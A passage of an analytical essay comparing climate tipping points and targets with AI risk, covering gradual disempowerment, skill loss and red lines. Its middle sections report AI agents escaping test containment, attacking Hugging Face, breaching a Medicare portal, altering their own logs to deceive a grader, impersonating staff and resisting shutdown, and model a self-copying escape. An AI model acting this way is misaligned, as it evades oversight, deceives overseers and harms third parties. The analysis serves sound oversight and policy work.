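thezvi, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, replies that such rights depend on what people can do when others ignore them. They can strike, rebel or refuse to work, but AI would remove much of that leverage. Pensioners also have working children who care about them and expect to grow old themselves. This makes the pensioners a weaker precedent, though laws can outlast the conditions that produced them. Norway was a well-established democracy before it found oil, and its citizens kept control of the money.

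Ownership would protect some people much better than others. A family that owned a tenth of an AI company might remain powerful for generations, while a bus driver with no shares would have only his vote. If the family's AI faithfully obeyed the family, power would be concentrated among a few people. That would contradict the claim that all of humanity loses control, but it would leave the driver little better off.

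Another objection is that people would resist. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises Kasirzadeh, as well as Kulveit and colleagues, for including only the feedbacks that make matters worse. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 partly to demand rules on AI. Many of the workers AI displaces will be skilled professionals, who may be good at organising. Stronger protections for workers might also soften the shock in the European Union. Even a forecast of disempowerment could help prevent it by alarming people into action.

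This is a good reason to doubt that people would lose power smoothly, but a weaker reason to expect them to win. Jedlička acknowledges that the machine-breakers often had only brief effects, that suppressing a revolt can strengthen the existing order, and that people could still lose control permanently. Timing probably matters most, since a strike that might stop the hospitals in 2030 might go unnoticed in 2060. A country that held back on its own could also fall behind economically and militarily, as Christiano expects.

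Humanity has survived the fall of many civilisations, which is some reassurance about the collapse Kasirzadeh describes as well. She answers that the modern world is far more connected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic does show that a shock can spread worldwide within months, but most economies recovered within a few years, so it is poor evidence that a collapse would be permanent.

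### What has been measured so far

Nobody has established a threshold for either scenario, and Kulveit and colleagues list finding one as a research priority. Kasirzadeh answers the objection that slow accumulation is too complex to predict by recommending a network of monitoring bodies. These bodies would track different sectors and share their data, as financial regulators do, but they would first need to know what to measure.

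Anthropic reported that AI wrote over 80% of its approved code in May 2026. That figure doesn't measure whether the company's engineers still understood the code or could have worked without the AI. A company that uses AI to write 99% of its code might still be able to stop tomorrow, while another might be unable to replace the 20% that runs its payments.

The share of firms that use AI has a similar problem, because it counts a bakery that uses AI to write its menus the same as a bank that lets AI decide on every loan, even though the bakery could stop using AI in an afternoon. Employment figures could also mislead. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) predicts that people will compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI alone, and a loan officer on such a team who approves whatever the AI recommends still counts as employed.

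Studies of lost skills come closer to measuring dependence. *The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) cites a study of 19 experienced doctors who used AI for twelve weeks to find growths in the bowel. When they stopped using it, their detection rate was 21% lower than before. In another study, students who had practised with GPT-4 scored 17% lower on an exam without it than other students did. A version that gave hints instead of answers caused no such decline, so the effect depends on how people use the AI.

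Park and colleagues built a model of this process. Human ability, H, runs from 0 to 1, and D is the share of tasks that people delegate:

dH/dt = α(H + 0.01)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

The first term is learning, which requires practice and is easier for people who already have some skill. The second term is forgetting, which increases with delegation. In a second equation, people delegate more when the AI is better than they are and when others delegate too. As with the ball and the ridge, there are two stable states, one in which people keep their skills and one in which they delegate everything and lose those skills.

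In simulations, how much of their ability people keep depends sharply on the AI's ability as a share of an expert's. Below 0.80, people keep more than 80% of their ability. At 0.85 they keep 59%, and at 0.90 they keep 16%. The paper's table gives GPT-4 an average of 0.86 at its release in March 2023, so if the model were right, the world would have crossed the threshold more than three years ago.

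There are good reasons to doubt this. The table averages scores on four tests, including medical and bar exams, but passing a bar exam is much easier for an AI than doing a lawyer's job. To test the model on whole countries, the team compared school maths results with internet use, but maths scores can fall for many other reasons.

The equation also gives a less pessimistic result than the paper, which says that people who have lost almost all their ability could not recover it even if the AI disappeared. With no delegation, the forgetting term vanishes, and ability rises from zero to one half in about twice the time it takes to rise from one half to nine tenths. In the model, people remain dependent mainly because they keep delegating to an AI that does the work better. A government that still wanted to could change that for essential services.

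In the simulations, making people do 20% of tasks without AI preserved nearly twice as much ability as letting them delegate freely. A hospital could similarly run one ward without AI for a day each month and record how long each diagnosis took and how many were wrong. This would measure dependence more directly than a count of firms and give staff some practice. If errors doubled within a year, the hospital could start retraining while it still employed doctors who remembered how to work without AI.

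## AI agents that can resist being stopped

A hospital whose doctors are out of practice may find it very hard to go back to working without AI, even though the AI does nothing to stop the hospital from doing so. An AI agent, which carries out long tasks with little supervision, could also work against the people who try to stop it.

### Passive and adversarial irreversibility

An AI agent that resists being stopped can search for weaknesses in the measures used against it, which the climate doesn't do. People trying to stop the agent therefore have to consider what it will try next and whether it has already got past their safeguards.

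Passive irreversibility occurs when physics or inertia makes a change hard to undo, as with storm damage, melting ice, lost skills and copies of published model weights. Adversarial irreversibility occurs when an agent, which can be an AI, a person or an organisation, acts to prevent the reversal. Climate change is partly adversarial too, because a coal company that lobbies against emission cuts makes warming harder to reverse. But the company can only influence what people do about the ice, and the ice itself does not act to resist attempts to save it.

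An AI agent that can tell when engineers are testing it may behave differently during the test and make the results misleading, as in Bostrom's treacherous turn. Satellite measurements of Thwaites Glacier don't have this problem, because measuring the glacier doesn't affect it.

### How an agent can change the dates

Suppose an agent has escaped onto computers that its developer doesn't control. There is one copy on day 0, and the number doubles every night. Once the developer finds out, a response team deletes 100 copies a day.

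Suppose the number of copies of an AI agent doubles every night, and a team can delete 100 copies a day. On day 7 there are 128 copies. If the team starts then, it deletes 100, the other 28 become 56 overnight, and the team deletes those the next day. If it starts on day 8, when there are 256, it deletes 100 and the other 156 become 312. A day later there are 424, even though the team has deleted another 100. The team therefore has to start by day 7 to delete every copy. Doubling the size of the team extends that deadline by only one day.

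Unlike a weed or a disease, which can spread in the same way, the agent can react to the team. If it hides its copies well enough that the team finds only 50 a day, the team has to start by day 6. If it also conceals the whole escape until day 10, there are 1,024 copies, and the team would have to find more than 512 a day. The work needed to reverse the escape grows every night that it goes unnoticed.

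The agent may also choose when the harm begins. It could do nothing harmful for a month after day 8, then attack as soon as somebody discovers it. A month would pass between commitment and harm, but people would have no time to respond after discovering the agent.

Nobody has reported an agent that did all of this. But in 2026, agents concealed some of their actions and repeatedly got around controls, and the dates show how long people took to notice.

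### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. It had turned off some of the models' usual safeguards and intended to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents managed to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in an attack on the model-sharing website Hugging Face.

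The agents were trying to raise their test score. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 93% of the tasks the agents discussed came from a set of 198 that none of OpenAI's models had solved. Some of these tasks were impossible because of faults in the test. The agents had found a way to cheat but wrongly expected the automatic grader to detect it, and METR thinks they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's analysis, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

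The technical report that OpenAI published in August gives most of these dates:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An OpenAI team sees an agent exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to similar activity, and they decide not to stop the test |
| 5 July | OpenAI finds that agents have taken over an internal system, and takes it offline |
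| 7 July | The tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents are communicating and reaching the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 19 July | A new alert at OpenAI starts an investigation |
| 20 July | OpenAI identifies its own agents as the likely attackers |

OpenAI recognised its part in the attack nine days after the break-in began, a week after it ended, and about eight weeks after a team first saw the agents in May. That team had the relevant facts, but the people in charge of the response on 5 July did not know what the messages meant. They repaired the containment, but a day after the tests resumed the agents had found another way through.

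Hugging Face noticed much sooner. It reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it had detected the intrusion earlier that week and removed the intruder. But it did not know whose model was responsible, so it could only defend its own computers. The company that could switch the agents off learned of the attack from Hugging Face's public announcement and contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a worried customer.

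Many of the agents' runs stopped early on 12 July, and METR does not know why. Nobody at OpenAI knew about the attack, so nobody there can have ended it on purpose. If the runs had continued for another week, Hugging Face would have had to keep fighting hundreds of agents alone. In less than 13 hours, the agents had already gone from running commands on one server to having high-level control of several groups of servers.

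Other agents kept working inside OpenAI's network until 19 July. That day, agents running a different model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access to a system. So switching off one set of agents may not be enough if later agents can continue its work.

The agents also looked for ways to change the records of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated contained successful alterations, all of them small. The agents made these changes to deceive the grader, but a false record would mislead a security team just as well. METR had roughly 1,300 very long transcripts and had to rely on AI systems to read much of them, though it describes those systems as often unreliable. It could have missed subtler changes, so 7% is better treated as a minimum.

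OpenAI says its current monitoring, which reads the models' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, but the company improved the monitor using what it learned from this attack, so the result is weak evidence that the monitor would catch a different one. Future agents may do something the monitor was not designed to detect, or reason in ways it cannot read.

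### The Medicare portal

On 18 June (early on 19 June in Australia), three weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, another OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. It failed to get unpublished data from one Australian agency, then broke into a portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance, and retrieved both public and non-public data.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages that the government gave to parliament to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review that covered billions of agent runs. On 10 September the company emailed a public tip-off address at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. Staff opened the email almost 36 hours later and confirmed the security flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office heard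 about the incident nine days after the email arrived.

By Australian dates, the delays were:

| Interval | Length |
|---|---|
| From the break-in to OpenAI's record of it | At most 54 days |
| From that record to the email | At least 29 days |
| From the email to confirmation | 5 days |
| Total | 88 days |

At least 34 of the 88 days passed after OpenAI knew about the breach. That delay happened because the company was slow to tell anyone and the agency was slow to read its mail, not because of anything the agent did. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese wanted to know why the government's own systems had not detected the breach either, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised and admitted it should have handled its response better.

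People can fix delays caused by slow email much more easily than they can outwit a clever agent, which is encouraging. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity behind its most severe alerts if they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. But these delays happened without any determined effort to deceive the people in charge, and an agent that tried to stay hidden would add to them.

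A later case went somewhat better. In October a company called Trajectory Labs gave agents an impossible task and told them repeatedly never to give up. According to GeekWeek's *Niewinny asystent?*, a Polish article, about 40 of them began probing Epoch AI's website on 20 October. Epoch AI's staff, like the target in the earlier case, noticed the activity without being told by the operator. They set up a message line for the agents, but the agents used it to impersonate Epoch employees. Trajectory Labs said the agents ran on Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch AI has not verified this. Trajectory Labs suspended all its tests on 2 November, 13 days after the first incident.

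### A temporary loss of control

People contained both the Hugging Face attack and the Medicare breach, and neither was a point of no return. OpenAI could shut down the agents behind the attack once it knew what they were doing. It found no evidence that the Medicare agent had read patient records or kept any access to the portal.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, nevertheless calls the July events a "significant loss of control", according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. The same article cites a United Nations scientific panel on AI, which defines loss of control as people being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. OpenAI failed to constrain its agents for some weeks. But it did not try to stop them until 20 July, and it succeeded when it did, so the events do not show that it was unable to stop them.

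The closest climate term is overshoot, because OpenAI's control fell below a safe level for a while and then recovered. But nobody has a counterpart to the inverse-square law for climate overshoot that would show how long a company can stay below that level. A week was evidently survivable with these agents, but it might not be with agents that copied themselves or tried to keep control.

One of METR's investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack a major warning shot that might be the last one. Visible failures have continued since then, including in October, but the worry is still reasonable. If a company finds ten incidents one year and two the next, its agents may have become more obedient or better at hiding. *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (Verma, 2026) argues that methods for detecting a loss of control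 have not kept up with what AI can do. If so, a falling count would be weak evidence that agents had become more obedient.

### Copying and shutdown in tests

An AI agent would need to copy itself to keep running outside its developer's computers. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that success rates on tests of the necessary skills rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years. These were controlled tests of separate skills, so a score of 60% does not mean an agent would escape 60% of the time.

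Suppose an escape takes five steps, and an agent has a 60% chance of completing each. It completes all five only 8% of the time. With unlimited attempts it would eventually succeed, but each failure gives defenders a chance to notice. If they notice one failed attempt in ten and then stop the agent, it has a 46% chance of getting out first. If they notice half of the failures, its chance falls to 14%. The danger an agent poses therefore depends heavily on how well defenders monitor it. Real developers also have defences that a test may leave out.

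The July attack provides newer evidence about some of these skills under real conditions. The agents got past security controls and used other people's accounts and computers. They took passwords, code and test data, but OpenAI's account does not describe them taking a copy of the model they ran on, so the attack does not show that they could run themselves on those computers.

Researchers have also tested whether models interfere with being shut down. In 2025 the research group Palisade Research gave models simple maths problems and warned them that the computer would shut down before they had finished. Some models disabled the shutdown, in some cases even when the researchers had instructed them to allow it.

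Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind thought the models interfered because the instructions did not make clear whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown mattered more. When they stated that the shutdown took priority, the models they tested allowed it. Palisade later found that clearer instructions reduced the interference but did not remove it in every model.

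The dispute is mostly about whether agents resist being stopped to keep themselves running or only to finish a task. The motive may not matter to someone trying to stop an agent, but it matters for preventing it from happening again. A clear rule about when to stop might be enough for an agent that is only trying to finish a task, but an agent trying to keep itself running would evade the rule. The July agents behaved more like the first kind, and they still took over parts of two companies' computers.

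Instructions and safeguards also made a large difference to agents like those in July. OpenAI later measured how often its models compromised the surrounding computers in the same test, and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the models ran with the instructions and software that ChatGPT customers get. But the number of agents matters too. If 3% of 20,000 agents misbehave, a hundredfold reduction cuts their number from 600 to six. Even six could matter, since a single agent started the main message board in July.

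More recent tests have not settled the question of motive. In August 2026, Stokel-Walker reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* that a British evaluation had found agents taking unauthorised actions online. In November, according to Hindustan Times, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written programs to secretly copy outgoing email to an outsider, but had never run them. OpenAI suspects this behaviour was a side effect of training models to resist manipulation, but is not sure.

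### The off switch

People run the chips, electricity and networks that AI agents need, and an agent stops at once if its computer loses power. This gives people an advantage they don't have over an ice sheet. Thwaites Glacier, for example, kept losing ice even in simulations without any ocean melting.

Controlling the network can also help a response team that started too late. On day 8 of the invented escape, there were 256 copies, and the team could delete 100 a day. If the team could stop the copies from spreading, it would delete them all in three days, so an escape that had looked committed could still be reversed.

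After 20 July, OpenAI used its control of its own computers in roughly this way. It blocked the test, cut most of the research computers' outside connections and rebuilt the systems that the agents had taken over. By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down all work with that family of models, but on 29 July they found one more version still running. The shutdown worked, but it took nine days to reach everything inside a single company, even though the agents were not trying to avoid it.

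Stopping an AI agent would take much longer if copies of it were running on other people's computers. A company can switch off its own data centre, but it has to persuade the operator of a foreign one to do the same, and it cannot find a copy on a computer in somebody's house. Lifland noted that, for now, an escaped agent would find few advanced chips to run on. This protection weakens as models become easier to run.

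The disruption caused by switching an AI off also matters. Pausing a test for an afternoon disrupts almost nothing, so OpenAI can do it even for an alert that is probably false. But if the AI ran a country's electricity grid and only one alert in a hundred was genuine, acting on every alert would cause 99 needless blackouts for each real danger, and the operators would soon learn to wait for better evidence. An agent could exploit this openly by making itself useful. If it ran the grid, the hospitals and the payment system, people might keep it on even after they stopped trusting it.

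Fear of a rival may also stop people from switching an agent off, as it does in *AI 2027*. An agent could pay people to keep its computers running, if it had money, or persuade them that it was being treated unfairly. Different people control the power to different computers, so one willing data centre owner may be enough to keep an agent running.

AI agents would no longer depend on people at all if AI-controlled robots could maintain the power stations and make new chips, but a few hundred agents cheating in a test are far from being able to do that.

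Even a perfect off switch does not undo what an agent has already done. Switching off the July agents did not take back the private data they had copied to public pages. For harms like this, or the release of a virus, the switch helps only if someone presses it before the agent acts.

A company can find out how long it takes to stop a model by practising. It could pick a model at random, tell staff to stop every copy within an hour, and then look for any they missed. If the drill takes nine days, and agents can spread through another company's servers in 13 hours, the company knows it has to detect them before they get out.

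## Temperature targets and AI red lines

Governments and AI companies need limits that they will reach while there is still time for action to work. A government that needs decades to cut emissions must start well before an ice sheet is nearly lost, and a company that needs nine days to switch off its agents must start before they are escaping. Climate negotiators have argued about such limits, in the form of temperature targets, since the 1990s. Campaigners now want governments to agree on red lines for AI, which are behaviours, uses or levels of capability that people declare unacceptable in advance.

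### How far below the danger a limit must lie

Suppose a boat is drifting towards a weir at two metres per second. The crew need 10 seconds to notice a warning buoy, 20 seconds to agree on what to do and start the engine, and 30 seconds for the engine to stop the boat. That makes 60 seconds, so the buoy has to float at least 120 metres upstream of the weir. The general rule is

margin = speed of approach × total response time

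The response time includes detection, decision and the time the action takes to take effect. If the river flows twice as fast, the buoy has to be 240 metres away. If the crew agree beforehand to start the engine whenever they see a buoy, they might save 15 seconds, and 90 metres would be enough.

The rule assumes the boat keeps its full speed until the end. If it slows evenly over the last 30 seconds, it covers 30 metres in that time instead of 60. If the current gets faster near the weir, 120 metres may be too little. The crew also have to measure the distance from the edge of the weir, where they can no longer stop, not from the rocks below it. Similarly, the margin for a climate or AI limit ends at commitment, even if the harm comes much later.

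*Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (Forster, Walsh and colleagues, 2026) estimates that human-induced warming reached 1.37°C in 2025 and is rising by 0.27°C per decade (range 0.2 to 0.4°C). If it takes 20 years to get from a decision to a stable temperature, the world would warm by about another 0.5°C in that time, or 0.4 to 0.8°C across that range. To stay below 2°C, governments would then have to begin responding in earnest at about 1.46°C, which the world will reach around 2029. To stay below 1.5°C, they would have had to begin at about 0.96°C, around 2010.

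### A window drawn from the ice ages

In the United Nations climate convention of 1992, governments agreed to prevent "dangerous" human interference with the climate, but they did not say how much warming that meant. The German Advisory Council on Global Change (WBGU), a group of scientists who advise the German government, proposed an answer in its *Szenario zur Ableitung globaler CO2-Reduktionsziele und Umsetzungsstrategien* (1995). Most earlier studies had started with emissions and calculated the warming. The council first decided how much people and nature could bear, then calculated which emissions would keep the world within those limits.

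To set a limit that would protect nature, the council started with the range of average global temperatures from 10.4°C in the last ice age to 16.1°C in the warm period before it. Present-day ecosystems took shape within that range, so the council expected drastic changes outside it. It widened the range by half a degree at each end, which gave an upper limit of 16.6°C. The average in 1995 was 15.3°C, 1.3°C below the limit. The world had already warmed by roughly 0.7°C since pre-industrial times, so the limit allowed about 2°C of warming in total.

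That extra half-degree made the limit less strict. The council explained that it had drawn its limits generously to avoid exaggerating the cuts that governments would have to make. A safety margin of the same size would instead have put the limit at 15.6°C, only 0.3°C above the temperature at the time.

The council's second limit works much more like a margin. It capped the speed of warming at 0.2°C per decade, because it thought that adapting to anything faster could cost more than 5% of the world's economic output every year. Within one degree of the upper limit, the permitted speed falls:

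permitted speed = 0.2 × √(degrees remaining)

The maximum permitted rate of warming is 0.2°C per decade when one degree remains before the limit, 0.1°C per decade when a quarter of a degree remains, and zero at the limit. The rate falls along the same curve as the speed of a car whose driver brakes evenly and stops exactly at a line. At these falling rates, the last degree takes 100 years, compared with 50 years at a constant 0.2°C per decade.

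In 1995 the council estimated that the world was warming by about 0.07°C per decade, well within the limit. Today the world is 0.63°C short of 2°C of warming. At that distance the council's formula would allow about 0.16°C per decade, and the actual rate is 1.7 times that. The formula is rough, since the council called its assumptions about costs an "educated guess". But the world is now warming faster than the council would have allowed even in the middle of its window.

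The council also calculated that emissions could keep growing as before for roughly 25 years, but would then have to fall by about 40% within a few years, which it could hardly imagine anyone achieving. It recommended instead starting cuts after about five years and continuing them at a little under 1% a year for more than 150 years. Governments did not do this, and greenhouse gas emissions averaged a record 54.6 billion tonnes a year between 2015 and 2024, according to Forster and colleagues.

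### What governments chose

Governments took up the 2°C target in the Copenhagen Accord of 2009 and formally adopted it under the UN climate convention in 2012. Shortly before the Paris conference of December 2015, Knutti, Rogelj and colleagues wrote in *A scientific critique of the two-degree climate change target* that no scientific assessment had ever defended or recommended a particular target, although many people believe that scientists had found 2°C to be safe. In their view, 2°C was a compromise between what policymakers thought achievable and what they thought tolerable.

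The German council derived its temperature limit by starting openly from two values, the preservation of creation and the avoidance of unreasonable costs. It used science to connect those values to a temperature, but science could not show that anyone ought to hold them.

Knutti and colleagues compare choosing a temperature target to agreeing on one speed limit for every road. Engineers can estimate how many people will die at 50 and at 70 kilometres per hour, but they cannot calculate how many deaths are acceptable. Similarly, scientists can estimate that very hot days become about six times as common at 1°C of warming and more than 20 times as common at 2°C. Whether to accept that is a political question, and farmers in Niger and Norway may answer it differently.

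It still makes sense to limit temperature. People have measured it for more than a century, and it rises roughly in proportion to cumulative carbon dioxide emissions, so a temperature target implies a fixed emissions budget. But a single limit cannot leave the right margin for every tipping element. By the central estimates, even a 1.5°C limit is too high to protect coral reefs, while it leaves the Atlantic circulation a margin of 2.5°C.

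By 2015 a group of experts reporting to the convention had rejected the idea that warming up to 2°C was safe. They preferred to call 2°C a "defence line" and said less warming would be better. More than a hundred countries wanted a limit of 1.5°C. The Paris Agreement combined the two, committing governments to keep warming well below 2°C and to pursue efforts to limit it to 1.5°C.

Under the margin rule, a 20-year response begun in 2015 would already have been five years too late. At today's rate of warming, human-induced warming would have been about 1.1°C that year, which left 0.4°C, or 15 years, before 1.5°C. Knutti and colleagues also thought 1.5°C was unlikely to be achievable without overshoot, and noted that nobody had settled whether the targets were ceilings or long-term goals that the world could temporarily exceed.

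### Passing 1.5°C

In 2024 the global temperature was 1.55°C above the pre-industrial level, according to World Meteorological Organization figures in News.at's *COP31* (2026). The difference fell to 1.43°C in 2025 and averaged 1.47°C from January to September 2026. WAM's *WMO State of Climate 2026 gives new meaning to phrase* (2026) reports that a strong El Niño, a natural warming of the Pacific, will probably raise the figure for the whole year.

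Hindustan Times' *1.5°C target out of bounds, overshoot likely in next few years* (2025) explains that the Paris limit refers to warming over 20 to 30 years, so one hot year does not breach it. Using such a long period prevents false alarms but delays detection of a real breach. If warming continues at 0.27°C per decade, the average of the previous 20 years will match the warming level of ten years earlier, so actual warming will be about 1.77°C when the average reaches 1.5°C. Forster and colleagues avoid most of this delay by estimating the human contribution for each year. Using a similar estimate, Climate Change Tracker's *Progress of Global Climate Change 2025* projects that long-term warming will reach 1.5°C in around four years unless emissions fall drastically.

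On 21 October 2026 the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) said in its yearly emissions report that the world can no longer keep the overshoot above 1.5°C to 0.1°C or less, according to Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026). The best path UNEP now considers starts from 2025, peaks at 1.7 to 1.8°C around mid-century and has about a 50% chance of returning to 1.5°C by 2100. The margin rule gives nearly the same peak. If governments slowed warming evenly from 0.27°C per decade to zero over 25 years, the world would warm by another 0.34°C, to about 1.7°C.

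They are not on course to do that:

| Year | Emission cuts on UNEP's best path | Cuts if countries fully keep their latest pledges |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 18% | 5 to 8% |
| 2035 | 45% | 11 to 15% |

(Both are relative to 2025.) To get back to 1.5°C, people would also have to take some 320 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide out of the air this century, and UNEP is unsure whether they can.

UNEP also changed the path against which it measures countries' pledges. It used to compare them with a path to 1.5°C that assumed cuts from 2020, which would have put the 2035 gap at 25 billion tonnes of emissions. Against the new path, the gap is 16 billion tonnes, according to a UNEP summary reposted as Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026). The change of path accounts for the whole nine-billion-tonne difference. UNEP had a good reason for the change, since a path that began in 2020 is useless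 as a guide in 2026, but a reader who saw only the two figures might think governments had made progress.

The target has not failed completely. Governments still use 1.5°C as the temperature to return to, and the president of the November 2026 climate conference, Murat Kurum, said it would continue to guide him, according to Hindustan Times' *Record global heat, rising climate risks, finance tensions dominate COP31 day one* (2026). In 2015 Knutti and colleagues thought the world was heading for 3 to 5°C of warming by 2100. UNEP now expects 2.8°C under current policies. Cheap solar and wind power probably explains much of that improvement, but UNEP also finds evidence that climate policies have reduced emissions. Some governments might not have adopted those policies without a target.

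### Planetary boundaries

In 2009 Johan Rockström and colleagues proposed limits that cover more than temperature. These planetary boundaries apply to nine processes that keep the Earth's environment fairly stable, such as the flow of fresh water and the variety of living things. The Human Quest's *The Nine Planetary Boundaries* (2026) describes a boundary as the level beyond which human interference creates a growing risk of large-scale, persistent or irreversible change. According to the latest yearly assessment, people have crossed seven of the nine.

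A planetary boundary should be set short of any tipping point, so crossing seven boundaries does not mean that seven systems have collapsed or are certain to. The boundary for carbon dioxide is 350 parts per million, the same as Hansen's target. The air already held more than 385 when Rockström's group proposed that boundary, and it now holds about 426.

Knutti and colleagues deny that 2°C separates a safe world from a dangerous one. They found little evidence of any such global temperature threshold, although some local systems have clear thresholds.

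### The call for AI red lines

On 22 September 2025, two civil society groups, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the United Nations General Assembly. Its signatories ask governments to agree on international red lines, with strong enforcement, by the end of 2026. More than 300 prominent people have signed, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's head of information security, Jason Clinton.

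The campaign gives examples of two kinds of red lines but does not endorse particular ones. Some concern how people use AI, such as letting it decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. Others concern what AI can do, such as copying itself without permission.

A red line on how AI is used needs little margin, because a government either gives an AI control of its missiles or doesn't, and it can keep to the line by refusing. The United States and China agreed in 2024 that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. A red line on an AI capability needs more margin, because the capability can appear during training before anybody has tested for it. The line therefore has to come early enough for someone to notice and respond.

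Not all of the campaign's example red lines would be triggered early enough to prevent a loss of control. One would forbid the development of AI systems that people cannot immediately switch off if they lose control. A company that discovers its AI is such a system by failing to switch it off has discovered this too late. A more useful red line might require the company to stop expanding its use of AI agents whenever a shutdown drill takes longer than an hour.

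Self-copying shows how to set a red line early enough to leave time to respond. Success rates on AISI's tests of the necessary skills rose by nearly 30 percentage points a year. If a company thought that a 90% success rate would be dangerous and needed a year to build better defences, it would have to start at about 60%. Waiting until 80% would leave it roughly four months. Progress may not be that steady, and the choice of 90% would be a judgement, much like the choice of 2°C.

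An international agreement would also take time. The campaign's plan for the end of 2026 is a United Nations resolution inviting negotiations, or a joint statement by ministers launching them, so even if governments met the deadline, they would only begin to negotiate. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which the campaign cites, does show that countries can ban dangerous technologies, but it came into force four years after countries began to sign it. By mid-2026 the campaign could point to six workshops, talks with diplomats from over twenty countries and broad agreement on six areas of risk, but no draft treaty.

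### Thresholds that move

It is easier to set a limit short of a point of no return if that point does not move. In *Silicon Boundaries*, Thomä and Caldecott (2026) apply the idea of planetary boundaries to AI and related technologies, including social media and robots. They define a silicon boundary as the point at which a technology's contribution to instability in society outweighs its benefits. They propose more than thirty boundaries in nine categories, from shared facts and democratic politics to financial stability, and warn that crossing them could lead to irreversible tipping points.

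They have not yet given any boundary a value. One of their diagrams lists 1.5°C for global warming but question marks for screen time, digital services and computing power. They explain that more carbon dioxide causes more warming wherever people emit it, while the same computer can help a hospital read scans or help a criminal imitate a relative's voice on the phone.

In Oxford Sustainable Finance Group's *AI could push society past points of no return, new research warns* (2026), Thomä describes the main difference between climate thresholds and silicon boundaries. Climate thresholds are physical, he says, and "the physics does not negotiate", whereas silicon boundaries depend on safeguards, institutions and how people respond. Good regulation can push a silicon boundary further away, and weak institutions can bring it closer.

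He wrongly lists 1.5°C and 2°C, which governments chose, among the physical thresholds, but he is right about ice sheets. The margin rule can show why the difference between chosen and physical thresholds matters in practice. Suppose a country's banking system becomes unstable once AI makes 60% of loan decisions without a person who could correct it. The share is rising by five percentage points a year, and regulators need two years to respond. If the threshold stays at 60%, they need a margin of ten points and must act at 50%.

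Now suppose banks dismiss their experienced loan officers as they automate, so that the threshold falls by three points a year. The gap then closes by eight points a year, and regulators need a margin of 16 points. If regulators instead make the banks keep and train those officers, and the threshold rises by three points a year, the gap closes by only two points a year and a margin of four points is enough. A regulator who measured only the spread of AI could therefore badly misjudge how much time was left.

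By August 2026, the web page for the Oxford Sustainable Finance Group's *Silicon Boundaries* programme described its aim as understanding how much AI society can productively absorb and how to raise that amount. This aim is attractive because it offers something better than a choice between using AI and being safe. But it also gives companies an easy excuse, because a company that has crossed a boundary can always claim that society will soon adapt enough to put the company back within it.

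Another difficulty with the definition is that the point at which costs exceed benefits need not be a tipping point. A social media site might make its users slightly unhappier every year without destabilising a country, while a new AI system might bring large net benefits until it caused a disaster. A regulator would want to know about both, but only the second needs a margin before a point of no return.

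Thomä and Caldecott are more persuasive about money. They cite an estimate that spending on data centres will total $2.9 trillion between 2025 and 2028, and point out that some of this computing power could lose its value if society limited AI, as coal reserves would under a strict carbon budget. Investors would then have a strong reason to fight the limit. The more companies build before governments agree on a limit, the longer agreement is likely to take.

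### A one-year response to AI

For AI, the margin rule needs a small change. The climate warms by a fairly steady amount each decade, but AI time horizons (the length of task an AI can complete) multiply by a fairly steady factor. Estimates of the recent doubling time range from 89 days to about four months. So the margin is also a factor:

| Total response time | Growth if horizons double every four months | Growth if they double every 89 days |
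|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2 times | 1.3 times |
| 6 months | 2.8 times | 4 times |
| 12 months | 8 times | 17 times |
| 24 months | 64 times | About 300 times |

Suppose a government wants new safeguards in place before anyone deploys AI agents that can complete a month of skilled work, or about 160 hours. If the safeguards take a year, the government must start on them when agents can do 20 hours of work, on the slower estimate, or a little over nine hours, on the faster one. At that stage the dangerous system would look a long way off, and many people would say the government was overreacting.

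The table also shows that cutting the response time from a year to a month reduces the necessary factor from 8 to 1.2. Nobody can replace the world's power stations in a month, but an AI company can prepare in advance by training its staff, setting up its safeguards and agreeing on who may stop a training run. Governments could similarly pass a law that takes effect automatically when independent testers report a certain result, which would remove most of the time needed to decide.

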